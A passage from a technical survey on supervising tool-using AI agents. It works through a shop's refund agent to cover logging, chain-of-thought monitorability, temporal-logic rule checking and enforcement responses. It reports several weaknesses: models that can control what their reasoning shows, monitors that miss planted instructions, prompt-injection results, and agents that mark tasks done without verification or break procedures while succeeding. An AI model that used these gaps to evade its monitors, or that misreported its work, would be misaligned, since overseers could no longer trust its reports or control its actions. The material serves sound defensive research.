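*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. A supervisor can use each of these for some check, but some are more reliable than others.

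User messages show what someone asked for. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. However, permission is hard to extract from ordinary prose. When Kekatos and colleagues searched STAC's user messages for approvals, a loose search found them in 14.5% of sessions and a strict one in 8.1%. The writer's identity also matters. If a customer tells the refund agent that the manager has already agreed, the trace contains only an outsider's claim of approval. A button that creates an approval event under the manager's own login avoids both problems.

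Tool results show whether a call worked. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded. A monitor that read only the requests would have counted those 40 as done. The share is small, but in the shop such a monitor would count a failed refund and its successful retry as two refunds, which could trigger a limit on the total. Tool results are also a common route for an attacker's text, so the supervisor has to record which system produced each one.

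The supervisor can use system state to check what the agent reports. In the same sessions, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files. For 186 of those items (57.8%), the record contained no test or other verification between the edit and the mark. Many may have been finished, but the agent's report was the only evidence. The refund supervisor can instead query the payment system before and after each call to see how much the shop has refunded on an order. The supervisor needs its own login for this, preferably read-only, and staff may change the same order between the two readings.

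Monitoring network traffic is most useful for agents with general-purpose tools. When a coding agent runs a script whose name reveals nothing, the connection log still records that the script contacted a hosting provider. A deletion like the one at PocketOS reaches the provider over the network whichever tool sends the request. But encryption usually hides the content, so a supervisor may know where a request is going without knowing whether it reads a file or deletes a database. The refund agent can reach outside systems only through its four narrow tools, so the shop gains little from monitoring its traffic unless that changes.

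### How far to rely on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, usually called the chain of thought, can reveal an intention that no single tool call shows. For example, the refund agent might write that it will split a payment to stay under the limit. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described it as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

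*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning. The model must write its reasoning down and need to do so for complex tasks. People must be able to read the text. The text must reflect the computation that led to the action. A monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour from the text, and reading it must improve on reading the actions alone. The text may not reflect the computation if the model justifies an answer it had already reached, writes text that aids its computation without describing it, or hides information in its choice of words.

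Developers' own tests suggest that some of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, using only its reasoning, only its actions, or everything. The second model did substantially better when it could see the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly so. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible.

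Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and still gave the correct answer. Astra may seldom use this ability without being asked, and OpenAI found no evidence that it can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires reasoning.

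That last finding is less reassuring for procedural rules than for complicated sabotage, because paying the wrong card or skipping an approval takes hardly any reasoning and may leave no trace in the written text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar pattern in the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when a condition shaped the reasoning before it.

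How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning also depends on what else it can read. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers several times, which lets them do more work without writing it down. Monitors that read only the final answers did much worse than those that read the reasoning. In several examples, more loops led to shorter answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, although the reasoning still did. By contrast, in OpenAI's sabotage tests, where Astra acted on copies of real software services, monitors that read the actions caught far more than monitors that read only the reasoning. The refund agent's situation is closer to these tests, because almost everything the shop fears involves a tool call.

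A monitor may also misjudge reasoning it can read. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models analyse code for security flaws and asked a jury of three other models to grade the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. For one of the analysing models, the jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three of the models, the jury recognised only four of 34 wrong analyses. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that when agents encounter planted instructions, monitors built on cheaper models miss decisions the agents have already formed in their reasoning.

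Many organisations cannot obtain the full text of a model's reasoning anyway. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries, while Anthropic offered several display modes and omitted the reasoning by default for some models. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

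It is safest for a procedural supervisor to treat an agent's written reasoning as a possible warning, but not as evidence that the agent has followed the procedure. If the refund agent writes that it plans to split a payment, the supervisor can send the session to a person. If the agent writes that the manager has approved, the supervisor should still look for the approval. Anthropic is stricter with its coding agent and hides the agent's prose from the classifier that checks its actions.

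### Privacy and storage

A fuller trace lets the supervisor check more rules, but it also exposes more data if someone steals it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data it retrieved. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 log records, in 16 of their 45 sessions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that rich logs can turn into surveillance of workers, and recommends limits on who may read them, for what purpose and for how long.

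Khan and K S built a prototype that filters each event before storing it. It keeps a short list of fields for each type of event and leaves out messages, commands and tool output. The stored record contained none of the credential-like strings and took up 20% as much space as the raw logs. A supervisor that compares card numbers needs more information than this, but it doesn't need the numbers themselves. The payment system can supply a token, a meaningless code that stands for one card, and the supervisor can check whether two tokens match.

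Deleting records too early can also stop a rule from working. In Khan and K S's data, when a later session reused files from an earlier one, the median gap between the two sessions was 8.8 days, so a monitor with one day of history would have missed most of these links. Likewise, the shop can enforce a limit on total refunds per order only if it keeps the refund history for as long as customers can make claims.

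A system can erase personal data and still keep evidence that the agent followed the rules. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), every decision adds a row to a log, and each row includes a hash of the row before it. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes. After a set period, the system erases a row's encrypted contents but keeps its hash and the decision. The shop could then delete a customer's details and still prove that someone approved the refund. But an administrator with full access could rewrite the entire log, so the system also has to store the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it.

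*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes more broadly between logs and audit records. Developers write log entries to find faults, and they choose what form the entries take and where to put them. An audit record has to use one format, cover every decision and reveal tampering. A supervisor's rules need equally consistent and complete records, because the monitor cannot detect a payment that a tool fails to log.

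### The fields the refund agent needs

For the refund of the broken lamp, the shop's record of step 6 could look like this:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:32 | Software around the agent |
| Session and actor | Session 5501, refund agent | Software around the agent |
| Tool and action | Refund tool, payment | List of tools kept by the shop |
| Order | 1187 | Tool call |
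| Amount | $38 | Tool call |
| Card | Token for the receiving card | Tool call |
| Source of the card token | Order lookup at step 3, a system only the shop can write to | Software around the agent |
| Approval | Number 204, for order 1187 and $38, granted at 14:31 | Policy tool |
| Refunded on this order before | $0 | Payment system |
| Refunded on this order after | $38 | Payment system |

The shop has to change three of its systems to produce this record. The order lookup must return the token of the card that paid. The policy tool must issue a numbered approval for a particular order and amount, instead of just the word "approved". The payment system must report earlier refunds, including those staff made by hand. The supervisor can then check the card and the total refunded per order.

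Hardship cases require another event, in which a named staff member approves an exception and gives a reason. Without it, the record of a refund on day 33 would be the same whether someone had considered the customer's illness or the agent had ignored the deadline. Managers also need records of refusals to compare how similar customers were treated. A refused customer's session contains no refund event, so the supervisor has to record each refusal with the order, the amount claimed and the reason for refusal.

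The shop can keep the text of conversations separately and delete it sooner, because none of the rules on cards, amounts or approvals uses it. Staff still need the text when they read a sample of sessions for pressure or threats. The rules do not require the shop to store the agent's written reasoning either. If the model's provider supplies the reasoning, the supervisor can scan it during the session and keep only the passages that led it to call in a person.

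## Writing rules that a machine can check

The refund agent's records now contain the facts needed to check the shop's rules, but the rules are still English sentences. "No refund before an approval" doesn't specify whether a session with no approval breaks the rule, or whether one approval can cover several refunds. The shop has to settle both questions before a monitor can apply the rule.

### From a sentence to a formula

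Temporal logic is a notation for statements about when events happen. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs, including programs that never stop. Agent sessions do stop, so Xiao and colleagues write the rules for their supervisor, ContrAgent, in a version of the logic for finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013.

A formula starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on one step of the trace. In ContrAgent, each action by the agent is one step, and a tool's result belongs to the same step as the call. The refund agent needs three predicates: "approved" (the policy tool returned an approval), "refund" (the agent calls the refund tool) and "amount ≤ 42". Formulas combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with four operators about time:

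| Operator | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | Next | There is a next step, and p holds there |
| F p | Eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | Always | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | Until | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

A $42 limit on each refund is easy to write as G (refund → amount ≤ 42), which means that at every step, if the agent makes a refund, the amount is at most $42.

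The shop's approval rule can be written as ((not refund) U approved) or G (not refund), which means that either an approval comes before any refund, or there is no refund at all. The first part, (not refund) U approved, is too strict on its own because "until" requires an approval to arrive at some point, so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would break the rule. Xiao and colleagues give both forms, and use the strict one in their own refund example, where every session must contain an approval.

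### The refund rules as an automaton

A standard procedure converts any such formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of states, which reads one event at a time and moves to a state that depends only on the current state and the event. The two refund rules together need three states. The automaton starts in "waiting", and each cell in this table gives the state it moves to:

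| Current state | Approval | Refund of $42 or less | Refund above $42 | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Violated | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton remembers only whether an approval has arrived and whether the agent has broken a rule. Separate code compares the amount with $42 and passes on the answer, so the automaton does not need a state for every possible amount. Here is how it handles three sessions:

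| Session | Agent's actions | State after each action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Look up order, get approval, refund $38, send email | Waiting, approved, approved, approved |
| No approval | Look up order, refund $38 | Waiting, violated |
| Over the limit | Look up order, get approval, refund $50 | Waiting, approved, violated |

In the last two sessions, the enforcer can block the refund before any money moves.

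A complicated formula can produce a very large automaton, and ContrAgent avoids building it in full. It stores a formula that the rest of the session must satisfy and updates it after each event. For the approval rule, the remaining formula becomes "true" when an approval arrives and "false" if a refund comes first. The work per event therefore does not grow with the length of the session. However, ContrAgent reports a violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen some steps after the violation has become inevitable.

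### Repairing the limit with a running total

Suppose the agent gets an approval and then issues three refunds of $30 on the same order. Each refund is $42 or less, so the automaton stays in "approved" while the shop pays out $90. The monitor has applied the formula correctly, but the managers presumably wanted to limit the total.

The fix is a counter that tracks the total refunded on the order. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor adds the amount to the counter and checks G (refund → total ≤ 42). The first refund brings the total to $30 and passes. The second would bring it to $60, so the enforcer blocks it. ContrAgent then undoes the rejected update, which returns the total to $30, so the agent could still refund the remaining $12. The counter should start from the payment system's figure for earlier refunds, or each new session would reset the limit.

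The approval rule has a similar gap, because one approval permits refunds on any order for the rest of the session. The rule can close this gap by tying each of the shop's numbered approvals to its order and amount and counting it only once. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a supervisor that treats user confirmations this way. When an agent acts on a confirmation, the supervisor marks it as used, even if the action fails, so a retry needs a new one. This prevents the agent from departing from what the user agreed to, but it means some extra questions after technical faults.

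### Rules that stay open until the session ends

The approval rule and the limit are safety properties, so every violation can be identified at a specific point in the trace. Once the agent has paid $50, nothing it does later can make the session compliant. "Send a confirmation after each refund" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. The shop can write it as G (refund → F email). If the agent has issued a refund but not sent the email, it has neither complied nor definitively failed, because it could still send the email.

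A monitor that must choose between "satisfied" and "violated" would mislead the shop here. Bollig's three verdicts add "undecided", and Xiao and colleagues divide that case further by asking what the verdict would be if the session stopped now:

| Verdict on an unfinished trace | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | No later event can break the rule | The approval rule, once an approval has arrived |
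| Currently satisfied | The rule holds if the session stops now, but a later event could break it | The limit, while the total is $30 |
| Currently violated | The rule fails if the session stops now, but a later event could repair it | The email rule, after a refund and before the email |
| Permanently violated | No later event can repair the rule | The approval rule, after a refund without approval |

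The email rule returns to "currently satisfied" when the agent sends the email. It never becomes permanently satisfied while the session is open, because another refund could require another email.

ContrAgent blocks an action only when a verdict becomes permanent. At the end of a session, it lists any open duties and prompts the agent to perform them. If the agent does not, the final verdict is a failure. The shop therefore has to define when a session ends, perhaps after an hour without a message, since customers often leave without saying goodbye.

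A stricter rule lets the supervisor block a violation earlier. G (refund → X email) requires the email to be the agent's very next action after a refund, so any other action violates the rule permanently. But this would also stop the agent from looking up the customer's address first, and the email would still go unsent if the agent did nothing more after the refund. Stating such duties is a separate problem from determining how far an enforcer can guarantee them.

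### Separating the agent's duties from its environment's

If a faulty policy tool approves refunds for the wrong amounts, the agent might follow its procedure perfectly and still overpay. ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) handles such cases by writing each rule as a contract with two formulas. The assumption states what the environment must supply, such as valid approvals from the policy tool. The guarantee states what the agent must do when the assumption holds, such as keeping refunds within the approved amount.

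The agent's side covers its own calls, their arguments and the resulting counts, while the environment covers tool results, user messages, permissions and other agents' actions. If an assumption fails permanently, ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment instead of a breach by the agent, and it can withhold the faulty result. The shop's staff then know whether to check the agent or the policy tool. This works only if someone can write a test for a valid approval, which may be difficult when the fault is a plausible but wrong amount.

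Contracts can also conflict. ContrAgent checks whether any trace could satisfy every assumption and guarantee. If none could, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that cannot all be satisfied. For example, the strict approval rule requires an approval in every session. If a manager adds a rule that forbids calls to the policy tool during maintenance, no session can satisfy both rules, and ContrAgent would report the pair.

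The search can miss conflicts that depend on a trigger. Suppose one rule requires an email immediately after each refund, and another requires a balance check immediately after each refund. A session with no refunds satisfies both, so the combined formula has a solution and the search finds no conflict. The shop could find this conflict by adding the condition that a refund takes place and running the search again.

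### What ContrAgent achieved on four benchmarks

With ContrAgent as an external supervisor, the SOPBench agent held back on 98% of forbidden tasks and completed 90% of permitted ones. Xiao and colleagues also tried a second language model that judged each call against the written procedure. With this judge, the agent again held back on 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones, because the judge blocked so many legitimate calls. The judge also added a median of 1.34 seconds per task, about ten times as much as ContrAgent.

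ContrAgent's advantage was largest for long procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, an agent that had the procedure only in its instructions completed 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent scored 100% on both permitted and forbidden tasks. But on tasks with only one or two constraints, the agent completed 78% of permitted tasks with ContrAgent and 93% with no procedure.

ContrAgent's results were weaker when its rules were replayed on older recordings. The rules caught about 75% of 5,435 SOPBench sessions in which one of 23 models had done something the procedures forbid. Correcting the most influential predicate by hand raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the monitor read events accurately and missed the other quarter because their library lacked the necessary rules. The 98% from the live test therefore doesn't measure how completely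 the rules cover the procedures.

On AgentDojo, the contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool result but not in the user's request. They block a call that would change something when its target is both untrusted and outside the task's set of legitimate targets. In recordings from 22 models, this would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. Part of the set of legitimate targets came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a live supervisor would not have. That may explain much of the difference from Kekatos and colleagues, whose narrower payment rule flagged 24% of harmless banking sessions. Another version of the contracts cut successful attacks to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues derived it from the same attacks they tested it on.

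Results on R-Judge show even more clearly how much a monitor's performance depends on where its rules come from. Xiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.8%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe (97.0%), with recall, the share of unsafe records that the monitor flags (87.0%). On the same records, the results of Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules work out to an F1 score of about 34%.

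Both teams used deterministic checks, so better logic does not explain the gap. Kekatos and colleagues fixed their rules in advance and checked only broad classes of action. Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from R-Judge's own list of ten risk types, and their predicates can also match patterns in messages and arguments. One important contract requires a new confirmation before an agent that has read untrusted content can send anything. The high score shows that rules written for a known list of risks can reproduce people's labels for those risks. It provides little evidence of how the same rules would do on a risk outside the list, and an organization that writes its own policy has no labelled list to start from.

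Like Claude 3.7, OpenAI's o4-mini reached the right outcome in some τ²-bench sessions while breaking a rule. In 46% of its successful telecom sessions, it broke a rule by acting before looking up the customer's data usage. The true number of breaches is probably higher, because the 37 rules leave out every requirement that depends on facts in the company's database. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Yu and colleagues found breaches in 52 of 239 retail sessions that the benchmark had scored as successes.

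### What other notations can express

ContrAgent's logic deals well with order, counts and duties that remain open, but some of the shop's rules fit other notations better.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can query the tools' current data at the moment of a call. For example, a rule that a refund must go to the card that paid can check the proposed card against the order database, even if the trace does not contain the original card. Agent-C's main building blocks are Before, After and Seq (one call followed by another), plus Forall and Exists for conditions on a single type of call. A Before rule can also require that an earlier call returned a certain result for the same order. Agent-C has no "next" operator, so a rule cannot require that an email come immediately after the refund, although Kamath and colleagues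 say they could add one.

Agent-C also checks all the rules together, whereas ContrAgent checks each contract separately. It combines the rules into one formula and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to determine whether the session could still end in compliance. Suppose the shop requires an email after each refund and forbids emails once a case is closed. If the agent issues a refund and then tries to close the case before sending the email, neither rule is broken yet, so ContrAgent would allow the call. Agent-C should find that the session can no longer satisfy both rules and reject the call.

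In tests on τ-bench, Agent-C kept every session within the encoded rules, largely because it is designed to refuse any call that breaks them. Agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is a more informative result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of retail tasks completed in compliance rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, the same model carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Tasks took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds with an open model, compared with 333 without a supervisor.

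Another gap is that the refund could be correct while the email to the customer gives the wrong amount. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds quantifiers, such as "for every", that range over values in the trace. A rule can then require that every file the agent opens is later closed, or that every name and number in its final answer appeared in some tool result. With the second rule, a monitor could flag a $48 refund amount in the email if no tool had returned that figure. It would miss a wrong amount that happened to appear in another tool result.

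AgentLTL also turns a set of rules into a score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the weight of the unbroken rules divided by the total weight. If the shop gave the approval rule a weight of 5, the limit 3 and the email 2, a session missing only the email would score 0.8. Elkoussy and Perez used such scores to train a small model, which improved its compliance by 17.5 percentage points on kinds of tasks it had not seen. When they used the rules to block calls and warn the agent, compliance rose for five of seven models. A score is useful for comparing or training agents but a poor basis for releasing a payment, because a session that skips only the approval would still score 0.5.

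A trace puts events in a single line, which can be misleading when several agents work at once. If a second agent summarises customers' attachments and the refund agent reads only the summaries, an instruction hidden in an attachment could influence a refund even though the refund agent never saw the attachment. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE (first circulated as a "policy compiler" named PCAS). FORGE draws a graph in which each event points to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that allows recursive definitions. For example, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. This rule marks the refund as tainted however many steps separate it from the attachment.

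FORGE cannot look inside a language model, so it treats each message as depending on everything the model had read. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with an agent that also received the user's request again after each set of tool results. One policy blocked important actions whenever untrusted text had entered the agent's context. It cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 83.7% to 33.2%. The other policy checked where each of an action's arguments came from and whether the user had asked for the action. It held successful attacks to 0.9% and let the agent complete 62.5% of harmless tasks.

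FORGE could also tie an approval to one working session of one agent. Without FORGE, a medical research system with several agents made 40 unapproved requests for drug data in 15 trials. Tying approvals to sessions eliminated these requests, and the answers stayed correct. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's rules can require an earlier event but not a later one. FORGE could block a refund without approval, but it could not require an email to be sent after the refund.

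Policy languages based on deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, treat such follow-ups as obligations. An action creates an obligation, a later action fulfils it, and a dispensation can waive it under stated conditions. The shop could require an email after each refund and waive it for customers who have asked for no emails. It could also state once that a legal duty overrides a shop rule. Temporal logic can express the same exception, but the author has to write it into every formula it affects. Deontic languages can also use hierarchies of categories, so that a rule about personal data covers card numbers without naming them. Common authorisation languages such as Cedar and Rego are mainly used to decide what to permit or prohibit, and other software has to track obligations.

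### Translating a policy document

Few shop managers can write temporal logic, so most projects have a language model translate the policy. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, turn policy documents into code that checks each tool call before it runs. The language model does the translation in advance, and the finished code is deterministic. In ContrAgent, a language model first writes a formula with blanks, such as "no A before B", and a fixed program then fills the blanks with predicates from a set list. The list keeps out invented predicates that nothing can evaluate, but the finished formula may still contain the wrong predicate.

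Yu and colleagues measured what goes wrong. They had an open model with 26 billion parameters translate the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench five times each, which gave 79 and 53 candidate rules. They then checked the candidates against the list of available tools and the arguments each tool accepts. This turned up defects in 29 airline rules (37%) and seven retail rules (13%):

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
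|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. The refund agent would have the same problem if "do nothing before approval" blocked the policy tool. The checker repaired the retail rule by exempting the authentication tools. After some rules were repaired, others rejected and duplicates merged, ten airline rules and five retail rules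 remained.

A stronger translator, a leading commercial model, still produced six rules that depended on missing arguments and one that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. The checks also test each rule separately, so they can miss conflicts between rules. If one rule forbids a policy check before the agent has requested a photo, and another forbids requesting a photo before the policy check, both rules pass but the agent can do neither.

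Some rules are structurally valid but wrong. One telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the company would want to send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded sessions from an agent with no supervisor. In sessions that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a phone line, so only the payment request rule needed correction.

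Back-translation could have caught this error without any recordings. ContrAgent turns each formula back into English for a person to review. "Never send a payment request while a bill is overdue" is obviously wrong to anyone who knows the business, even if they cannot read the formula. The method is weaker if a language model writes the English, because the model may write a sentence typical of such policies and hide the mistake. A fixed template for each operator would produce clumsier sentences but would not hide errors this way.

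Reading the rules one by one does not reveal a missing rule. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking both coverage, meaning that each requirement in the document has at least one formal rule, and faithfulness, meaning that the document supports each rule. Coverage seems to be the more common problem. Yu and colleagues cite tests of another system, AgentSpec, in which about 96% of the rules a model wrote for robots were correct, but the model found only 71% of the rules it should have.

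Yu and colleagues' own results show the same weakness. With the translated rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that breached the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. Of the 40 retail breaches that remained, 21 fell under two requirements that the translation had left out. One of these requirements governs where a refund may go, as the refund agent's card rule does. The handwritten rules used for scoring also missed some of these breaches until an audit exposed the gap.

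More encouragingly, Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules for the retail policy that performed as well as handwritten ones, although it added some redundant checks. The comparison used only one benchmark and one small agent model, so it does not show that translation is reliable for other policies.

Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the policy. The τ²-bench policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers a single change or a whole list that the agent has just read out. The unsupervised airline agent broke the rules in 66.3% of its data-changing calls if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one confirmation covers the list. Most of the 52 successful retail sessions with breaches also become compliant under the looser reading. The policy's author has to choose between the readings,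 because no translator can resolve the ambiguity.

The shop can find many of these errors with a short set of invented sessions and the verdict it expects for each:

| Test session | Expected verdict | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the policy tool before any approval | Allow | The approval rule blocks the tool that grants approvals |
| A customer asks a question and wants no refund | No violation | The rule requires an approval in every session |
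| The agent refunds exactly $42 after approval | Allow | The formula uses "less than" instead of "at most" |
| The agent proposes three $30 refunds on one order | Block the second and third | The limit applies only to single payments |
| The agent refunds order 1187 with an approval for order 1190 | Block | The approval is not tied to an order |
| The agent makes a refund and sends no email | Violation when the session ends | The monitor never checks open duties |

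Staff should take the tests' expected verdicts from the original policy rather than the formula, or the tests will repeat the translator's mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues that has a language model invent examples of compliance and violation, and regenerates the code until it passes tests based on them. This saves work, but a model that misunderstands a sentence in the policy can make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

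## Deciding what happens when a rule is broken

If the refund agent proposes to pay $50 when the limit is $42, the monitor can report the violation with certainty. The shop still has to choose what the enforcer does about it. The possible responses differ in what they can guarantee:

| Response | In the refund example | What it can guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | End the session before the payment | The agent takes no further steps in this session | Unfinished duties stay unfinished |
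| Drop the action | Refuse the payment and let the agent continue | This payment does not happen | The agent may try again or give up |
| Replace the action | Create a pending refund for staff to release | The action that runs obeys the rule | The replacement may not do what the customer needs |
| Insert a missing step | Send a standard confirmation email | The step happens, if the enforcer can perform it | The enforcer cannot supply a manager's consent |
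| Switch to a safe fallback | Hand the case to a simple program that acknowledges the claim | Whatever the designers have shown about the fallback | A suitable fallback may not exist |
| Ask a person | Let staff accept or refuse the payment | Nothing happens until someone decides | The answer may be late or careless |

A supervisor can use different responses for different rules. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues attach a response to each contract, and the default is to block the call.

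### What stopping the agent can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program and halt it just before it would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons. A monitor observes only a single run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. The monitor cannot predict what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later event will repair it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

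Let P be the set of runs that obey the rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some i such that σ[..i]τ is outside P for every continuation τ. The $42 limit meets this condition, but the rule that an email must follow each refund does not.

In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The shop has the same problem if, after a refund, it blocks every call except the confirmation email. Because each run must obey the rule by itself, a monitor also can't enforce "treat similar customers alike" unless the shop counts all its sessions as one long run.

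Some safety properties are also unenforceable, because a monitor can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. One example policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by refusing the login, even though it can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If the deadline arrives with no delivery, the monitor cannot prevent the violation by refusing an action. Likewise, the shop can enforce "no second refund on an order within 24 hours" by refusing calls, but it cannot enforce "every customer gets an answer within 14 days" that way.

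Halting monitors combine well. If the shop runs one for approvals and another for card numbers, together they enforce both rules. However, Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors running together may leave the system no way to finish its task, even if each alone would leave one. The shop should check for this when it adds a rule, because a session that can never finish may still obey every prohibition.

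### What dropping and inserting actions adds

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two requirements for any enforcer. Soundness means that the enforcer's output always obeys the rule. Transparency means that the enforcer preserves the meaning of any program behaviour that already obeys the rule. An enforcer that refuses every refund is sound with respect to the $42 limit but not transparent, because it also blocks valid refunds.

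An enforcer called a truncation automaton can only accept an action or halt the program, and it can enforce only safety properties, as in Schneider's result. An edit automaton can suppress an action before it takes effect, or insert one that the program did not request. It can also imitate a truncation automaton, because suppressing all later actions has the same effect as halting.

The extra power comes from holding actions back. Suppose the shop wants no refund to go out without a confirmation email. When the agent calls the refund tool, the enforcer holds the call and reports success. When the agent writes the email, the enforcer releases both. If the agent never writes the email, the refund never goes out. Databases use the same method for transactions, where either every change in a group takes effect or none does.

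Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any "renewal property", provided that doing nothing obeys the property and a program can decide whether any finite run obeys it. An endless run obeys a renewal property exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "any run that does something must eventually perform an audit".

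An enforcer that holds actions back until no follow-up is outstanding cannot handle every duty to follow up. Suppose one agent handles many orders in an endless session. It refunds order A, refunds order B, emails A, refunds order C, emails B, and so on. Every customer eventually gets an email, but after the first refund at least one email is always outstanding, so the enforcer would hold everything back forever. The shop can avoid this by giving each order its own session.

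Holding actions back also assumes that the monitor can pretend they have happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide to undo the email. A monitor also cannot insert some actions, such as those that need a secret key it lacks. Pretending can also mislead a language model, which may then tell the customer that her money is on its way while the refund is still waiting. It is better to give the model an honest result, such as "refund held until the confirmation email is ready".

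### Events that the supervisor cannot prevent

In supervisory control theory, Ramadge and Wonham divide events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. Their examples of uncontrollable events include a machine breaking down and a network losing a packet. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) treats an agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool results, human decisions and incoming messages as uncontrollable.

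Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically happen and K the set that the designer wants to allow. K̄ (K with a bar) also contains every beginning of a sequence in K. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

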